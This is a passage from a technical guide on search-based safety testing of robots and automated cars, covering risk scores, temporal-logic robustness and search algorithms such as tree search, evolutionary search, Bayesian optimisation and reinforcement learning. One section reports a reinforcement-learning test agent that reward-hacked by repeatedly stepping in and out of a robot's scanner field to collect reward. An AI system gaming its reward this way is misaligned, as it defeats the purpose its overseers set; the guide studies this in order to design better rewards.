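
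The better order depends on the specification. If all contact with a moving robot is forbidden, the touch is a violation and should rank higher than the near miss. Under rule B, the touch is harmless and the near miss is arguably closer to an injury, so the earlier score seems the better guide. Neither score stops a search from settling on a contact too gentle to count as a violation, as one search did in the cell with the pressure-sensitive mat.

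The earlier study also turned its score, c, into a penalty of −1/c whenever a run ended without a violation. A worker who ended far from the robot had c = 0.01 and a penalty of −100. At c = 0.5 the penalty was −2, and at c = 1 it was −1. Coming within reach of the robot therefore improved the result by 98, while doubling the score after that improved it by only 1. The penalties rank the runs correctly, but a search that averages them learns mostly to approach the robot and very little about what to do once there.

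### The force limits after the 2025 revision

Huck took F_max from ISO/TS 15066, which was published in 2016 because the 2011 edition of the main robot standard, ISO 10218, did not address collaborative robots. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) describes how the 2025 edition absorbed the specification. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* includes power and force limiting in its safety requirements but puts the contact limits in Annex M, which is "informative", meaning that it gives guidance and not requirements.

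The new edition also has more legal weight in Europe. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the EU listed it on 7 September 2026 as a harmonised standard under the Machinery Directive, so a manufacturer who follows it can presume that a machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A tester setting up a score now should take F_max from Annex M rather than an older study and note the edition in the log.

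The new edition limits "reduced speed" to 250 mm/s, the same value as the threshold in Huck's score. Contact below this speed can still be harmful, as the trapped hand shows.

A risk score based only on a force limit can also mislead a search. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) points out that the permissible force is the permissible pressure multiplied by the contact area, which depends on the robot's shape, tool and posture. Suppose the pressure limit is 2 N/mm² and the edge of a metal part touches the hand over 20 mm². The permissible force is then 40 N rather than 150 N, so the 103 N blow to the free hand scores 3.58 instead of 1.69 and is a violation. Huck left pressure out because the contact area changes as the body deforms and is hard to estimate. This is reasonable for a padded arm, but a search guided by force alone will underrate the danger of sharp workpieces and tools.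 For those, assuming a deliberately small fixed contact area would be better than leaving pressure out.

### Scores for driving

In driving tests, the score usually comes from the gap between two vehicles. Time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed, so it is the time until impact if neither vehicle changes speed. If a car at 15 m/s is 20 metres behind another at 10 m/s, the time to collision is 20/5 = 4 seconds. Minimum distance is the smallest gap during the run. If the rear car holds its speed for one second and then brakes at 5 m/s², it closes 5 metres before braking and another 2.5 metres while braking, so the minimum distance is 12.5 metres. The shortest time to collision in this run is 3 seconds, when braking begins. A lower value of either measure means more danger, so the search minimises it.

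Minimum distance and time to collision can give opposite indications of risk. Two cars that travel 2 metres apart at the same speed have a very small minimum distance and an infinite time to collision, although even slight braking by the front car could cause a crash. Two cars standing 2 metres apart in a traffic jam have the same values and are in no danger. A search that minimises distance alone may use up its simulations on traffic jams, and one that minimises time to collision will miss tailgating. Infinite values also cause problems for many search algorithms. Using the inverse of the time to collision avoids them, because it is 0 when the gap is not closing and 0.25 per second when the time to collision is 4 seconds.

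The score can be very simple when the requirement is to stay in the lane. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) uses the largest distance between the centre of the car and the centre of the lane during a run, and counts the run as a failure if this distance exceeds a fixed limit. If the limit is 2 metres, a run with a largest deviation of 1.4 metres is safe with 0.6 metres to spare. The score always agrees with the specification because the specification is a limit on that same distance.

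### Deriving the score from the rule

Control engineers get the same agreement for more complicated rules by calculating the score from the rule itself. They write the rule in temporal logic, a notation with operators such as "always" and "eventually", then calculate the robustness, which is the margin by which a run meets or breaks the rule. The calculation has four steps.

1. For a simple comparison such as x ≥ c, the margin is x − c.
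2. For "A and B" it is the smaller of the two margins, and for "A or B" the larger.
3. For "always" it is the smallest margin at any time in the run.
4. For "eventually" it is the largest.

A positive value means the run meets the rule, and a negative value means it breaks the rule. The search looks for the lowest value.

The aviation rule from Corso and colleagues requires two aircraft to be at least 500 feet apart horizontally or at least 100 feet apart vertically at every moment. Each distance minus its minimum gives a margin, and the larger margin counts because meeting either minimum is enough. Suppose a run has three moments. At the first, the aircraft are 2,000 feet apart horizontally and 40 vertically, so the margins are 1,500 and −60, and the larger is 1,500. At the second, the distances are 600 and 60, so the margins are 100 and −40, and the larger is 100. At the third, the distances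 are 450 and 130, so the margins are −50 and 30, and the larger is 30. The robustness of the run is the smallest of these three results, 30 feet. If the vertical distance at the third moment had been 80 feet, the margins would have been −50 and −20, and the run would have broken the rule by 20 feet.

"Eventually" does the opposite and takes the highest value over the time window. If a vehicle must come within 10 feet of its goal in the next 100 seconds but gets no closer than 14 feet, the robustness is −4 feet.

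The method guarantees that the sign of the score agrees with the rule (a value of exactly zero is a borderline case), but not that scores differ usefully between safe runs. Rule B calls a state safe if d > 0 or F < F_max, so its margin is the larger of d and F_max − F. If the simulator reports zero force whenever there is no contact, and the limit is 150 N, the margin is 150 in every run without contact, whether the robot passed at 3 metres or at 3 centimetres. The search is then no better than random sampling until the first contact. Using the force that a collision would cause at the current speed solves this, because the margin is then the distance whenever that force is above the limit.

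The example also mixes metres with newtons. The quantity with the larger numbers tends to determine the score when the rule joins its conditions with "or", and to have no effect on it when the rule joins them with "and". Dividing each margin by a typical value of its quantity, such as the limit itself, makes the margins roughly comparable.

### A mobile robot and two ways of paying for risk

A search that scores each state also needs a way to combine those scores into one for the whole run. Huck and colleagues compared two ways in their 2023 mobile-robot study. In that study, ceiling cameras send the worker's position to the robot's controller, which predicts where the worker will go and plans a path round them. Laser scanners on the robot trigger a stop if this fails.

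A collision scored 100 × (1 + v_H·v_R/V), where v_H and v_R are the speeds of the human and the robot and V is the product of their maximum speeds. The score for a collision was therefore between 100 and 200, and was 125 if both were moving at half their maximum speed. If the robot was moving without contact, the score was e^(−d), which is never more than 1. In all other cases it was 0.

Both guided searches used proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses trial and error to adjust how the worker chooses actions so that it earns more reward. One search received the risk score as a reward at every time step, so its rewards added up over the run. The other received a reward only at the last step, equal to the highest score of the run. Random search was the baseline.

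The worker and robot started on crossing paths, head-on, or with the robot coming up from behind. The robot had either no scanner or one with a field radius of 1.25 or 2 metres. Three starts, three scanner settings and three methods make 27 configurations. Huck and colleagues ran each configuration with three random seeds, which gave 81 searches of up to 20,000 runs each, or up to 1.62 million runs in total.

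The paper reports that the learner rewarded for the maximum found more collisions than random search in 24 of the 27 configurations, and the learner rewarded for accumulated risk did so in 19. But the 27 configurations include the choice of method, so a learner can be compared with random search in only nine combinations of start and setting. The 24 and the 19 probably count pairs of searches, since three seeds for each combination would make 27 pairs. The advantage is clear on either reading, but the evidence comes from nine related situations with one robot, which is narrower than "27 configurations" suggests.

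Finding more collisions did not mean finding many more kinds of collision. Huck and colleagues sorted the collisions into nine possible types, or eight without a scanner, using features such as direction, speed and whether the scanner had already triggered. The table adds up their counts over the three starts.

| Robot setting | Maximum reward | Accumulated reward | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
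| No scanner | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| 1.25 m field | 18 of 27 | 18 of 27 | 15 of 27 |
| 2 m field | 20 of 27 | 19 of 27 | 20 of 27 |
| Total | 62 of 78 | 61 of 78 | 59 of 78 |

Without a scanner, all three methods found every type of flaw. With the larger field, random search did as well as the better learner. Guidance found more types only with the smaller field. Huck and colleagues had feared that a learner would fix on one high-scoring collision and miss the rest, but this did not happen. They add that the learners found more examples of each type, which makes a search less likely to miss a type by bad luck. Still, a score that rewards only danger helped little here in finding different flaws. Huck and colleagues suggest also rewarding behaviours that differ from earlier ones.

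### Why hovering paid better than colliding

The learner with accumulated rewards often engaged in reward hacking, meaning that it raised its reward in a way that did not serve the purpose of the search. The worker stepped in front of the robot, which raised the score and triggered the scanner, then stepped out of the scanner field so that the robot started again. The worker repeated this until time ran out.

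Repeated near misses can earn more than a collision, even though a collision earns at least 100 and a near miss at most 1, because a collision ends the run and a near miss can be repeated at every time step. At an assumed 20 time steps per second, a 30-second run has 600 steps. If rewards are simply added up, a worker who stays half a metre from a robot that moves half the time earns e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.61 on each of 300 steps, or about 182 in total. A collision with both at half speed earns 125, plus the little that the worker collected on the way.

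A collision at full speed would score 200, more than hovering, but the controller and the scanner are there to prevent it. If one attempt in two succeeds, an attempt scores about 100 on average, while the score from hovering is nearly certain.

The comparison depends on the assumed step length. With five steps per second, hovering scores only about 46, and a sure collision at half speed scores far more. But a collision attempt that succeeds one time in three averages 42, still slightly less than hovering. Learning algorithms also usually discount later rewards, which makes hovering less attractive but reduces the value of a collision that takes a long time to arrange.

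Rewarding the maximum risk score removes the incentive to hover. Hovering at half a metre earns 0.61 whether it lasts one second or thirty, and no near miss can earn more than 1. A collision earns at least 100, so attempting one is worth more on average than any amount of hovering if the attempt succeeds more than one time in a hundred. Huck and colleagues found no reward hacking in the searches that used this reward.

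They had first tried ending any run in which the worker stayed in the scanner field for a long time without a collision, because persistent hovering stalled some simulations completely. This reduced the problem but did not remove it. Even with this rule, a search with accumulated rewards took 57 hours on average across the nine combinations, compared with 34 hours with the maximum reward.

The tester could instead raise the reward for a collision, but would have to guess how far. With 600 steps, the reward must exceed 600 to be sure of beating the best possible hovering, or 6,000 if one attempt in ten succeeds. Using the maximum risk as the reward avoids this guess, but a single reward at the end does not show which of several hundred actions led to it, which should slow learning. In this study, the learner rewarded for maximum risk still found more collisions. Accumulated risk is the better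 choice where harm builds up over time, for example when testing how long a car follows too closely.

### Checking a score before using it

The mobile-robot formula needs another correction. As written, it gives 100 points for any collision, including one where the worker walks into a robot that has already stopped, which the study's own specification treats as safe. A learner could therefore earn 100 points without finding any unsafe behaviour, so the formula's first case should apply only to collisions that the specification labels unsafe.

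Driving scores have a similar weakness. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) objects that these scores reflect only the resulting risk, so a search that raises them cannot ensure that conditions stay normal. If another car pulls out 5 metres ahead while travelling 10 m/s slower, the time to collision is half a second. The test gets an excellent score, but hardly any driver could avoid the crash, so the crash reveals nothing about the software. Because the score cannot distinguish an unfair test from a flaw in the software, the simplest protection is to limit what the tester can do.

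The same work warns that ignoring performance can hide failures of the autopilot. A car that stops at a junction and does not continue will keep a large minimum distance. If the specification covers only collisions, neither the score nor the verdict will reveal this failure. A second rule, such as requiring the car to reach its destination within a certain time, would reveal it.

A tester can find most such errors before running the full search. In about an hour, the tester can script half a dozen short runs by hand, including a distant pass, a near miss, a permitted touch, a clear violation and a long spell of loitering near the robot, and rank them by danger before looking at their scores. If loitering scores higher than the violation, the reward needs changing. A hundred random runs then show whether the score varies enough. If ninety of them have the same score, the search will have almost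 nothing to guide it. Someone should also watch the highest-scoring runs early in the guided search. Collision counts alone would not have revealed the hovering in Huck and colleagues' work, since that learner still beat random search in most configurations.

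## Choosing and running a guided search algorithm

Once the score ranks runs sensibly, an algorithm uses the scores of earlier runs to choose the next one. Every algorithm divides its runs between variations on the highest-scoring runs so far and runs unlike any before. If nearly all the runs are variations, the search can get stuck at a local optimum, a behaviour that scores higher than all similar ones, and miss a more dangerous behaviour elsewhere. If nearly all the runs are unlike earlier ones, the search is little better than random. The choice of algorithm depends mainly on what the search varies and how many runs the tester can do.

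### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search suits testers that act in separate steps. It stores what it has tried as a tree, where the root is the starting state, each branch is an action by the tester, and each node is the state reached by the actions leading to it. For each branch, the search records how many runs have taken it and their average score. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) sets out line by line the version that Huck and colleagues used for the virtual factory worker.

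Every run goes through the same four steps:

1. **Selection.** The search starts at the root and moves down the tree, choosing at each node among the actions it has already tried there.
2. **Adding an action.** At some node a widening rule calls for a new action. The search draws one at random, simulates it and adds the resulting state to the tree.
3. **Random completion.** From the new node onwards, the search draws all remaining actions at random until the run reaches an unsafe state or its maximum length.
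4. **Feeding the score back.** The search updates the count and the average score of every branch in the tree that the run passed through.

In a run of eight actions, for example, the search might take two from the tree, add a third and draw the other five at random. Nearly the whole run is random early on, but the search becomes more selective as the tree grows.

The widening rule adds a new action at a node as long as the number already tried there is below k·N^a, where N is the number of visits to the node, k and a are settings, and a lies between 0 and 1. Without this limit the search would prefer any untried action to any tried one, and *Online algorithms for POMDPs with continuous state, action, and observation spaces* (2017) points out that the tree then stays very shallow. The virtual worker has 36 actions, so trying every pair of opening actions would take 1,296 runs, about four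 times the 320 that each search had.

The two settings matter with so few runs. If k and a are both 0.5, the search tries only nine of the 36 opening actions in 320 runs and may never try the dangerous one. If k is 2 instead, the search tries all 36, but each gets only about nine runs on average, which is weak evidence for preferring one over another.

When the rule does not call for a new action, the search picks the tried action with the highest value of

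Q + c·√(ln N / n)

where Q is the action's average score, n is the number of times the search has taken it from this node, and c is the exploration constant. The second term is a bonus for actions that the search has rarely tried.

Suppose a node has had 9 visits. The first action has an average score of 0.6 over 6 visits, the second has 0.4 over 3 visits, and k and a are both 0.5. The widening limit is 0.5 × √9 = 1.5. The search has already tried two actions, so it will not add a third until the node has had more than 16 visits. For now, it chooses between the two. Since ln 9 is 2.20, the square root is 0.61 for the first action and 0.86 for the second.

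| Exploration constant | First action | Second action | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 + 0.30 = 0.90 | 0.4 + 0.43 = 0.83 | first |
| 1.0 | 0.6 + 0.61 = 1.21 | 0.4 + 0.86 = 1.26 | second |

With the larger constant, the search takes the action that has done worse so far, because three visits are not much evidence against it. Suppose this run scores 0.8. The new average is the old one plus (new score − old average)/n. Since n is now 4, the average rises to 0.4 + 0.4/4 = 0.5, and on the next visit the search chooses the second action again, by 1.26 to 1.22. If the run had scored 0, the average would have fallen to 0.3 and the search would have gone back to the first action.

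The constant has to match the scale of the scores. If all the scores in this example were 100 times as large, the averages would be 60 and 40, and a constant of 1.0 would add less than one point to either, so the search would almost never return to the second action. Penalties for safe runs in the virtual-worker study range from −1 to −100. With a constant copied from a study with scores between 0 and 1, the search would hardly explore.

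Huck and colleagues print the selection rule without the logarithm, as Q + c·√(N/n). In the example, this version picks the second action even with a constant of 0.5, by 1.27 to 1.21. The difference matters more in long searches, because the share of visits that go to the weaker action settles at a fixed level, here about 36% if the averages stay at 0.6 and 0.4, instead of shrinking towards zero as it does with the logarithm. The logarithm is probably missing only from the printed formula, since the paper says it describes the algorithm in simplified form and refers readers to Lee and colleagues, whose pseudocode includes it. But a search programmed from the printed rule will waste many more runs on poor actions. Another common form, printed in *Gaussian Process Aggregation for Root-Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search with Continuous Actions* (2025), has 2 ln N in place of ln N, so a constant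 of 0.5 in that form corresponds to 0.71 in the ln N form.

Averaging scores is a weakness in safety testing because the tester wants to find the single worst run. Suppose ten runs begin with the same action, and one is a near miss that scores 0.95 while the others score 0.05. The average is 0.14, so the search will rank that action below one whose runs all score 0.3. Lee and colleagues also found that the highest-scoring run often occurs during random completion, which the tree does not record. Their algorithm therefore stores the highest-scoring run separately, and a tester should log every run anyway.

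The method works even with a simulator that cannot save and reload its state. Lee and colleagues tested collision-avoidance software that was a compiled program with hidden state, so their search returns to a node by restarting the simulation and repeating the inputs that led there. Each pass through the four steps therefore requires one complete run. Replaying the inputs works only if the same inputs always give the same result.

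In six robot cells with planted hazards, tree search needed fewer runs on average than random search. Tree search is less suitable for continuous parameters because it treats each value as a separate branch, so a run at a walking speed of 1.50 metres per second contributes nothing to its estimate for 1.51.

### Evolutionary search with several objectives

An evolutionary search keeps a group of scenarios, called the population, and makes new ones by combining and altering the best. It needs no tree or fixed sequence of actions, so it can handle almost any scenario that a program can split into parts and modify. It can also optimise several scores at once, so users don't have to decide in advance how to weigh distance against speed, for example.

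The usual algorithm is NSGA-II, and one round of it works as follows:

1. Simulate every scenario in the population and record its scores.
2. Combine pairs of scenarios (crossover) and make small random changes to the results (mutation).
3. Simulate the new scenarios.
4. Rank old and new scenarios together, keep the best and start the next round.

The algorithm ranks scenarios by dominance. One scenario dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. Suppose the aim is to bring a car close to a pedestrian while the car is moving fast. Scenario A ends with 0.5 metres between them at 1.0 m/s, B with 0.3 metres at 0.6 m/s, and C with 0.6 metres at 0.8 m/s. A dominates C because it is closer and faster. Neither A nor B dominates the other, so both go into the top group, called the Pareto front, and C goes into the next. If a group is too large to keep whole,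 the algorithm keeps the scenarios whose scores lie farthest from their neighbours'. *TESTNAV* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) explains that ranking by dominance is better than adding the scores up with weights because fixed weights draw the search towards one part of the front.

*Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) applies evolutionary search to scenarios of varying size. Each scenario is a list of driving tasks, one for each automated car, plus the timing of any traffic lights. Crossover cuts the lists of two scenarios at random points and swaps the ends. Mutation moves a car's starting point by up to 50 metres, changes its speed or destination lane, or adds or removes a car. The search maximises the number of times the cars change their plans in response to their surroundings, favours scenarios unlike earlier ones, and keeps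 the number of cars low. A check then discards scenarios that no driver could complete, such as those where two cars start in the same place. Tree search would be awkward here because there is no natural order in which to choose the cars.

In many studies, a second program learns from the results and guides the evolutionary search. Sorokin (2024), in *Guiding the Search Towards Failure-Inducing Test Inputs Using Support Vector Machines*, tested an automated valet-parking system with a pedestrian who crosses the car's path from the right. The search varied the car's speed (0.1 to 3 m/s), the pedestrian's speed (0.5 to 2 m/s) and the time at which the pedestrian starts walking (0 to 5 seconds). After a few rounds of the evolutionary algorithm NSGA-II, the method trains a support vector machine to learn a boundary between failing and passing scenarios. It then draws 30 new scenarios from the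 region predicted to fail, simulates them and starts the next rounds from the best results so far.

The rival method used a decision tree, which can only divide the space into boxes, and boxes fit this problem badly. If the pedestrian starts 4 metres from the car's path, setting off after 1 second at 1 m/s and setting off after 3 seconds at 2 m/s both mean arriving after 5 seconds. A box that contains both of these cases also contains a pedestrian who arrives after 3 seconds and one who arrives after 7, and the car may miss both. A support vector machine can follow the curve formed by the combinations of delay and speed that give the same arrival time.

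With 1,000 simulations per search and ten repetitions, the new method found 93 distinct failing tests on average, against 69 for the decision tree and 28 for random search. To count distinct tests, Sorokin divided the two scores, distance and speed, into 50 intervals each and counted the cells of the resulting grid that contained a failure. The 93 tests therefore differ in how close and how fast the car was, but one flaw, such as late braking, could have caused them all. It is also somewhat unclear what counted as a failure, because the requirement is a distance of at least 0.8 metres, while the printed rule uses a threshold of 0.8 on a converted scale where 1 means a collision, and the two may not be equivalent.

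Failures were also common enough for random search to fill 28 cells. A support vector machine can only learn a boundary once it has examples from both sides, and Sorokin warns that the guidance may be weaker on systems that rarely fail. A system close to release should rarely fail, so guided search is unlikely to have the same threefold advantage over random search there.

Evolutionary search needs a fairly large number of evaluations. Arif and colleagues tested image and language models on 1,296 combinations of input corruptions, such as blur and changes in brightness. Their search recovered the full Pareto front up to 2.15 times as fast as other search methods, but it still had to evaluate between 36% and 89% of the combinations. In a space that small, testing every combination takes little more computation and guarantees that nothing is missed. They also ran 5,120 trial searches to choose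 the population size and two other settings, which would take too long with a slow simulator.

Running simulations in parallel makes it easier to complete as many as the search needs. The scenarios in one round are independent, so twenty simulators can run twenty scenarios at once. *Drivora* (Cheng, Briand and Zhou, 2026) presents a system for doing this with the CARLA driving simulator and reports that the number of scenarios completed in a given time rose almost in proportion to the number of simulators. Tree search is harder to speed up this way because each choice depends on the previous run's score.

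The score that guides an evolutionary search limits what it can find. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026) compared a two-stage search with AV-Fuzzer, an older method guided by how close the vehicles come to each other. The two-stage search first looks for traffic conflicts and then turns them into collisions. Both methods found a similar number of collisions, but the two-stage search found 11 types on average, compared with 5 for AV-Fuzzer.

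### Surrogate models and Bayesian optimisation

If one simulation takes ten minutes, 1,000 runs take a week. It then pays to spend some computing time on choosing each run carefully. A surrogate model is a statistical model, fitted to the runs so far, that predicts the score of scenarios the search has not yet simulated. Bayesian optimisation uses such a model to choose the next run:

1. Simulate a small initial set of scenarios, spread over the whole space.
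2. Fit the surrogate model to their scores.
3. Use the model to find the most promising scenario that the search has not yet tried.
4. Simulate it, add the result to the data and return to step 2.

The surrogate is usually a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar scenarios have similar scores. For every scenario it gives a predicted score μ and a standard deviation σ, which is small near earlier runs and grows with distance from them. The GP-UCB rule picks the scenario with the highest μ + β·σ, where β, like the exploration constant in tree search, sets how strongly the search favours uncertain scenarios. Suppose scenario A has a predicted score of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and scenario B has 0.6 and 0.3. With β = 0.5 the search simulates A (0.85 against 0.75), and with β = 2 it simulates B (1.2 against 1.0).

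Another rule, Thompson sampling, draws one random curve that is consistent with the data and simulates the scenario where that curve is most critical. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* used this rule and ended the search early once it had found an example from every known group of critical scenarios. This is convenient in an experiment where earlier simulations have already revealed the groups, but a tester with a new system doesn't know how many there are and has to stop when the budget runs out.

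*Where World Models Break* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear comparison of search methods limited to very few runs. It tested world models, which are neural networks that predict what will happen next and that robots can use as internal simulators for planning. In the main task, a robot has to push a block to a goal. The search varied starting conditions, such as the positions of the robot and the block, and a high score meant that the network's prediction was badly wrong. Each method ran 64 searches, and each search could try 64 of the 12,016 possible inputs.

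Out of 64 searches per method, random search found an input with a score of at least 1.60 in 7 (10.9%), GP-UCB in 26 (40.6%), and the new method, BasinLens, in 35 (54.7%). By the formula for random search, 7 hits imply that about one input in 550 reaches the threshold. Random search would then need roughly 290 runs per search to match GP-UCB's success rate and 440 to match BasinLens's, although an estimate from seven hits is rough. On a simulator that takes ten minutes per run, GP-UCB would save about a day and a half per search compared with random search.

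BasinLens takes proposals from the Gaussian process and adds variants of the best inputs so far, each made by replacing one named quantity, such as the robot's starting position, with another permitted value. Its lead over GP-UCB at this threshold could be chance (p = 0.061). Its best score was higher on average, at 1.572 against 1.547 (p = 0.0027), but that gain is small, and most of the benefit came from using a surrogate at all.

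In the same work, simpler methods sometimes did as well as BasinLens or better. When only one factor varied, GP-UCB did slightly better than BasinLens. On a smaller grid of combined factors, random search found a top-5% input in 82.8% of searches and the standard BasinLens in 80.3%, while two modified versions reached 96%. In four studies of Atari games, where the search varied the opening actions, random search or a standard upper-confidence-bound search did best. Shi and colleagues conclude that their additions help most when the inputs are of different kinds and interact.

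A search guided by a Gaussian process relies on the assumption that similar inputs have similar scores, which suits speeds and positions better than sequences of actions. *AutoODD* (2025) notes that in high-dimensional spaces the model often rates many directions as equally promising, which leaves the search without useful guidance. The time needed to fit the model also grows with the cube of the number of runs. Fitting 500 runs is trivial, but fitting 20,000 takes 64,000 times as much computing.

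### Policies trained by reinforcement learning

Tree search, evolution and Bayesian optimisation produce particular runs, whereas reinforcement learning produces a policy, a neural network that takes in the current situation and returns the tester's next action. The trained tester can therefore react to what the system under test does and start from situations that did not occur in training.

In each training cycle, the policy controls the tester for a batch of runs, choosing its actions partly at random. The algorithm then works out which actions led to more reward than expected in their situation and changes the network to make them more likely. For example, if the simulated worker turns left in 30% of cases when the robot approaches from the right, and those runs score well, the next version of the policy will turn left more often. Proximal policy optimisation, the algorithm in the mobile-robot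 study, discourages large changes in one update so that a few lucky runs cannot overturn everything the policy has learned. With the common limit of 20%, the 30% would rise to about 36%.

This caution is one reason training takes so many runs. Huck and colleagues gave tree search 320 runs per robot cell, while the learners in the mobile-robot study had up to 20,000 each. Even so, the learners found only slightly more types of collision than random search. On a simulator that needs one minute per run, 20,000 runs would take about two weeks. Training a learner is therefore best for fast simulators and for long runs in which the tester must keep responding to the system under test, for example by steering a pedestrian around a moving robot.

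Whether a reinforcement learner beats random search can depend on its design. *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) repeated an earlier experiment and could not confirm the reported advantage of reinforcement learning over random testing, but a redesigned learner, better suited to the situations and actions in the problem, did outperform random testing. *DeepQTest* (2023) compares its learner with both a random strategy and a greedy one, which always takes the action with the best immediate reward. The greedy baseline is a useful check because the problem does not need learning if the greedy strategy does as well as the trained policy.

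### Scenarios proposed by generative models

The methods described so far vary numbers and actions that someone has already listed. Since about 2023, researchers have also used language models and other generative models to write scenarios. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reviews 91 such studies. The models create scenarios from descriptions, rebuild recorded ones and modify existing ones. Common problems are poor results in situations that are rare in the training data, difficulty with specialised tasks, and heavy computing requirements.

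The simplest approach is to ask a language model for scenarios and run them without returning the results, but then the model can't improve on its first ideas. *Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) puts two language models in a loop with CARLA. Each scenario gives each of two other cars a target speed and a position relative to the car under test, such as front left, for each of six ten-second periods. With eight possible positions, the positions alone allow 8¹², or about 69 billion, scenarios. A small model (GPT-5 nano) proposes ten scenarios at a time and receives the results of the last ten. If collisions stop becoming more frequent or earlier, a stronger model (GPT-5 mini) writes a line of advice for the next batch.

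The new method was compared with PAFOT, a genetic algorithm that searches the same grid of positions, and with ChatScene, which generates scenarios from text without feedback. It ran ten searches in each of two settings, with about 450 scenarios per search.

| Measure | Teach-to-Crash | PAFOT | ChatScene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios that ended in a collision | 90.8% | 79.1% | 64.0% |
| Collisions per simulated hour | 136 | 179 | less than a third of Teach-to-Crash |

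The language models produced the most collisions per scenario, and the genetic algorithm produced the most per simulated hour, though its results varied much more between searches. Which measure matters more depends on whether the number of scenarios or the simulated time limits testing.

The experiment leaves open how much the language models contributed, because it did not include a random search on the same grid. Random positions might also cause many collisions, since every scenario keeps two cars next to the car under test for a minute. The figures also do not show a benefit from the stronger model. In the first setting, scenarios written with its advice made up 78% of all scenarios and produced 77% of the collisions. Their collision rate was 90.8%, against 92.6% for scenarios written without advice. The two groups are not strictly comparable, because the advice came only when progress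 had stalled, but a tester should try the cheaper model alone first.

A high collision rate can also mean that the scenarios are unfair, giving the car no chance to avoid a collision. Ghazal and colleagues counted a collision as avoidable if, at any point in the last two seconds before it, the car had five metres of free space to the side or enough distance to stop. By this rough test, 80% of collisions were avoidable when the car's target speed was 48 mph, but only 40% were when it was 60 mph.

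One way to keep generated scenarios fair is to have a language model write the rules of the scenario and a conventional solver plan the movements. In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), a language model turns a description into a temporal-logic specification that also states which vehicle each condition may move. The solver plans the attacking vehicle's movement first, then the response of the car under test. Separate programs judged 203 of the 204 accepted scenarios valid. The public data could express 16 of the US regulator's pre-crash situations, and the method covered 11 of them. It produced valid scenarios more often than a search that added up weighted scores, even when those weights were tuned for each family of scenarios. When the solver did not plan in this order, 41% of cut-in scenarios became collisions with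 a car that had not yet reacted.

Other methods learn normal movement from recorded traffic. In *Learning from Risk*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses vehicle paths into a short list of numbers and converts such lists back into paths. Their search changes the compressed numbers, so the resulting paths still resemble real driving. A language model sets the weights of several risk measures, including time to collision and sideways distance, based on a description of the scene. The resulting risk score needs the same checks as a hand-written one.

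Do, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *SPHINX* that most generators rely on general knowledge of traffic or on whether a crash occurred, and that neither reveals why the driving software failed. Two crashes with the same score may have different causes, such as late recognition of another vehicle and unstable steering. Their method examines which parts of the image influenced each decision, how uncertain the decision was and how steadily the software steered. A model that reads images and text writes a diagnosis, and a language model uses it to design the next scenarios. The main convenience of the other methods is that they don't need access to the inside of the driving software, but this one does. Unlike the evaluations above, the one in *SPHINX* measures how much the software improves after retraining on the scenarios, not how many failures a tester finds within a budget.

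On this evidence, language models are most useful for suggesting types of scenario, such as a second vehicle blocking the escape route. Finding the exact speed and timing at which a scenario becomes dangerous takes less compute with a numerical search, and the results are easier to reproduce. It is sensible to have the model propose a few dozen scenario types, then check them for fairness and run a short Bayesian or evolutionary search on each.

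### Matching the algorithm to the task

The time each run takes usually narrows the choice of algorithm quickly. In 24 hours, one simulator completes 24,000 runs at 3.6 seconds each, 1,440 at one minute or 48 at half an hour. Forty-eight runs are far too few for reinforcement learning and would barely cover two rounds of an evolutionary search. The figures below are rough guides based on the experiments described so far, and they assume a single simulator unless stated otherwise.

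| Algorithm | Search space it suits | Runs needed | Affordable cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search without repeats | A short list of action sequences, or any space that nobody has tested yet | Enough to cover the list, or about 3/p to find failures of probability p | Any, if failures are common |
| Monte Carlo tree search | Sequences of separate actions from one starting state, in a repeatable simulator | Hundreds to thousands | Seconds |
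| Evolutionary search | Scenarios with mixed or varying parts, or several scores at once | About 1,000 or more | Seconds, or minutes with parallel simulators |
| Bayesian optimisation | A few continuous parameters, such as speeds, positions and timings | Tens to a few hundred | Minutes to hours |
| Reinforcement learning | Long runs in which the tester must react, or many starting states | Tens of thousands | A few seconds at most |
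| Language-model proposals | New types of scenario that nobody has listed | Tens to hundreds, followed by a numerical search | Seconds to minutes, plus the cost of the model |

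## Finding likely failures and estimating how often they occur

A search rewarded only for finding danger will use any behaviour available to the tester, however unlikely. If the simulation lets another car swerve into the oncoming lane at the last moment, the search will soon find that head-on crash, even though such crashes almost never happen. Some sequence of events leads to a collision in nearly any open environment, so engineers also need to know which failures are likely and how often the system will fail in use.

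Corso and colleagues call these two tasks most-likely-failure analysis and failure-probability estimation. Unlike falsification, which accepts any failure, both need a probability model of disturbances such as sensor errors, gusts of wind and other people's movements.

### Adding probability to the reward

Adaptive stress testing makes the search prefer likely failures. At each time step t the tester applies a disturbance xₜ, which has probability p(xₜ | sₜ) in the current state sₜ. Lee and colleagues reward the search as follows:

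- log p(xₜ | sₜ) at every step before the last
- R_E at the last step, if the run ends in a failure
- −d at the last step, if it does not, where d is the miss distance

The total reward for a run that fails is therefore R_E + Σ log p(xₜ | sₜ). The search adds rewards, but the probabilities of successive steps multiply, so the formula uses logarithms, whose sum is the logarithm of the product. Among runs that fail, the one with the highest total is thus the most probable.

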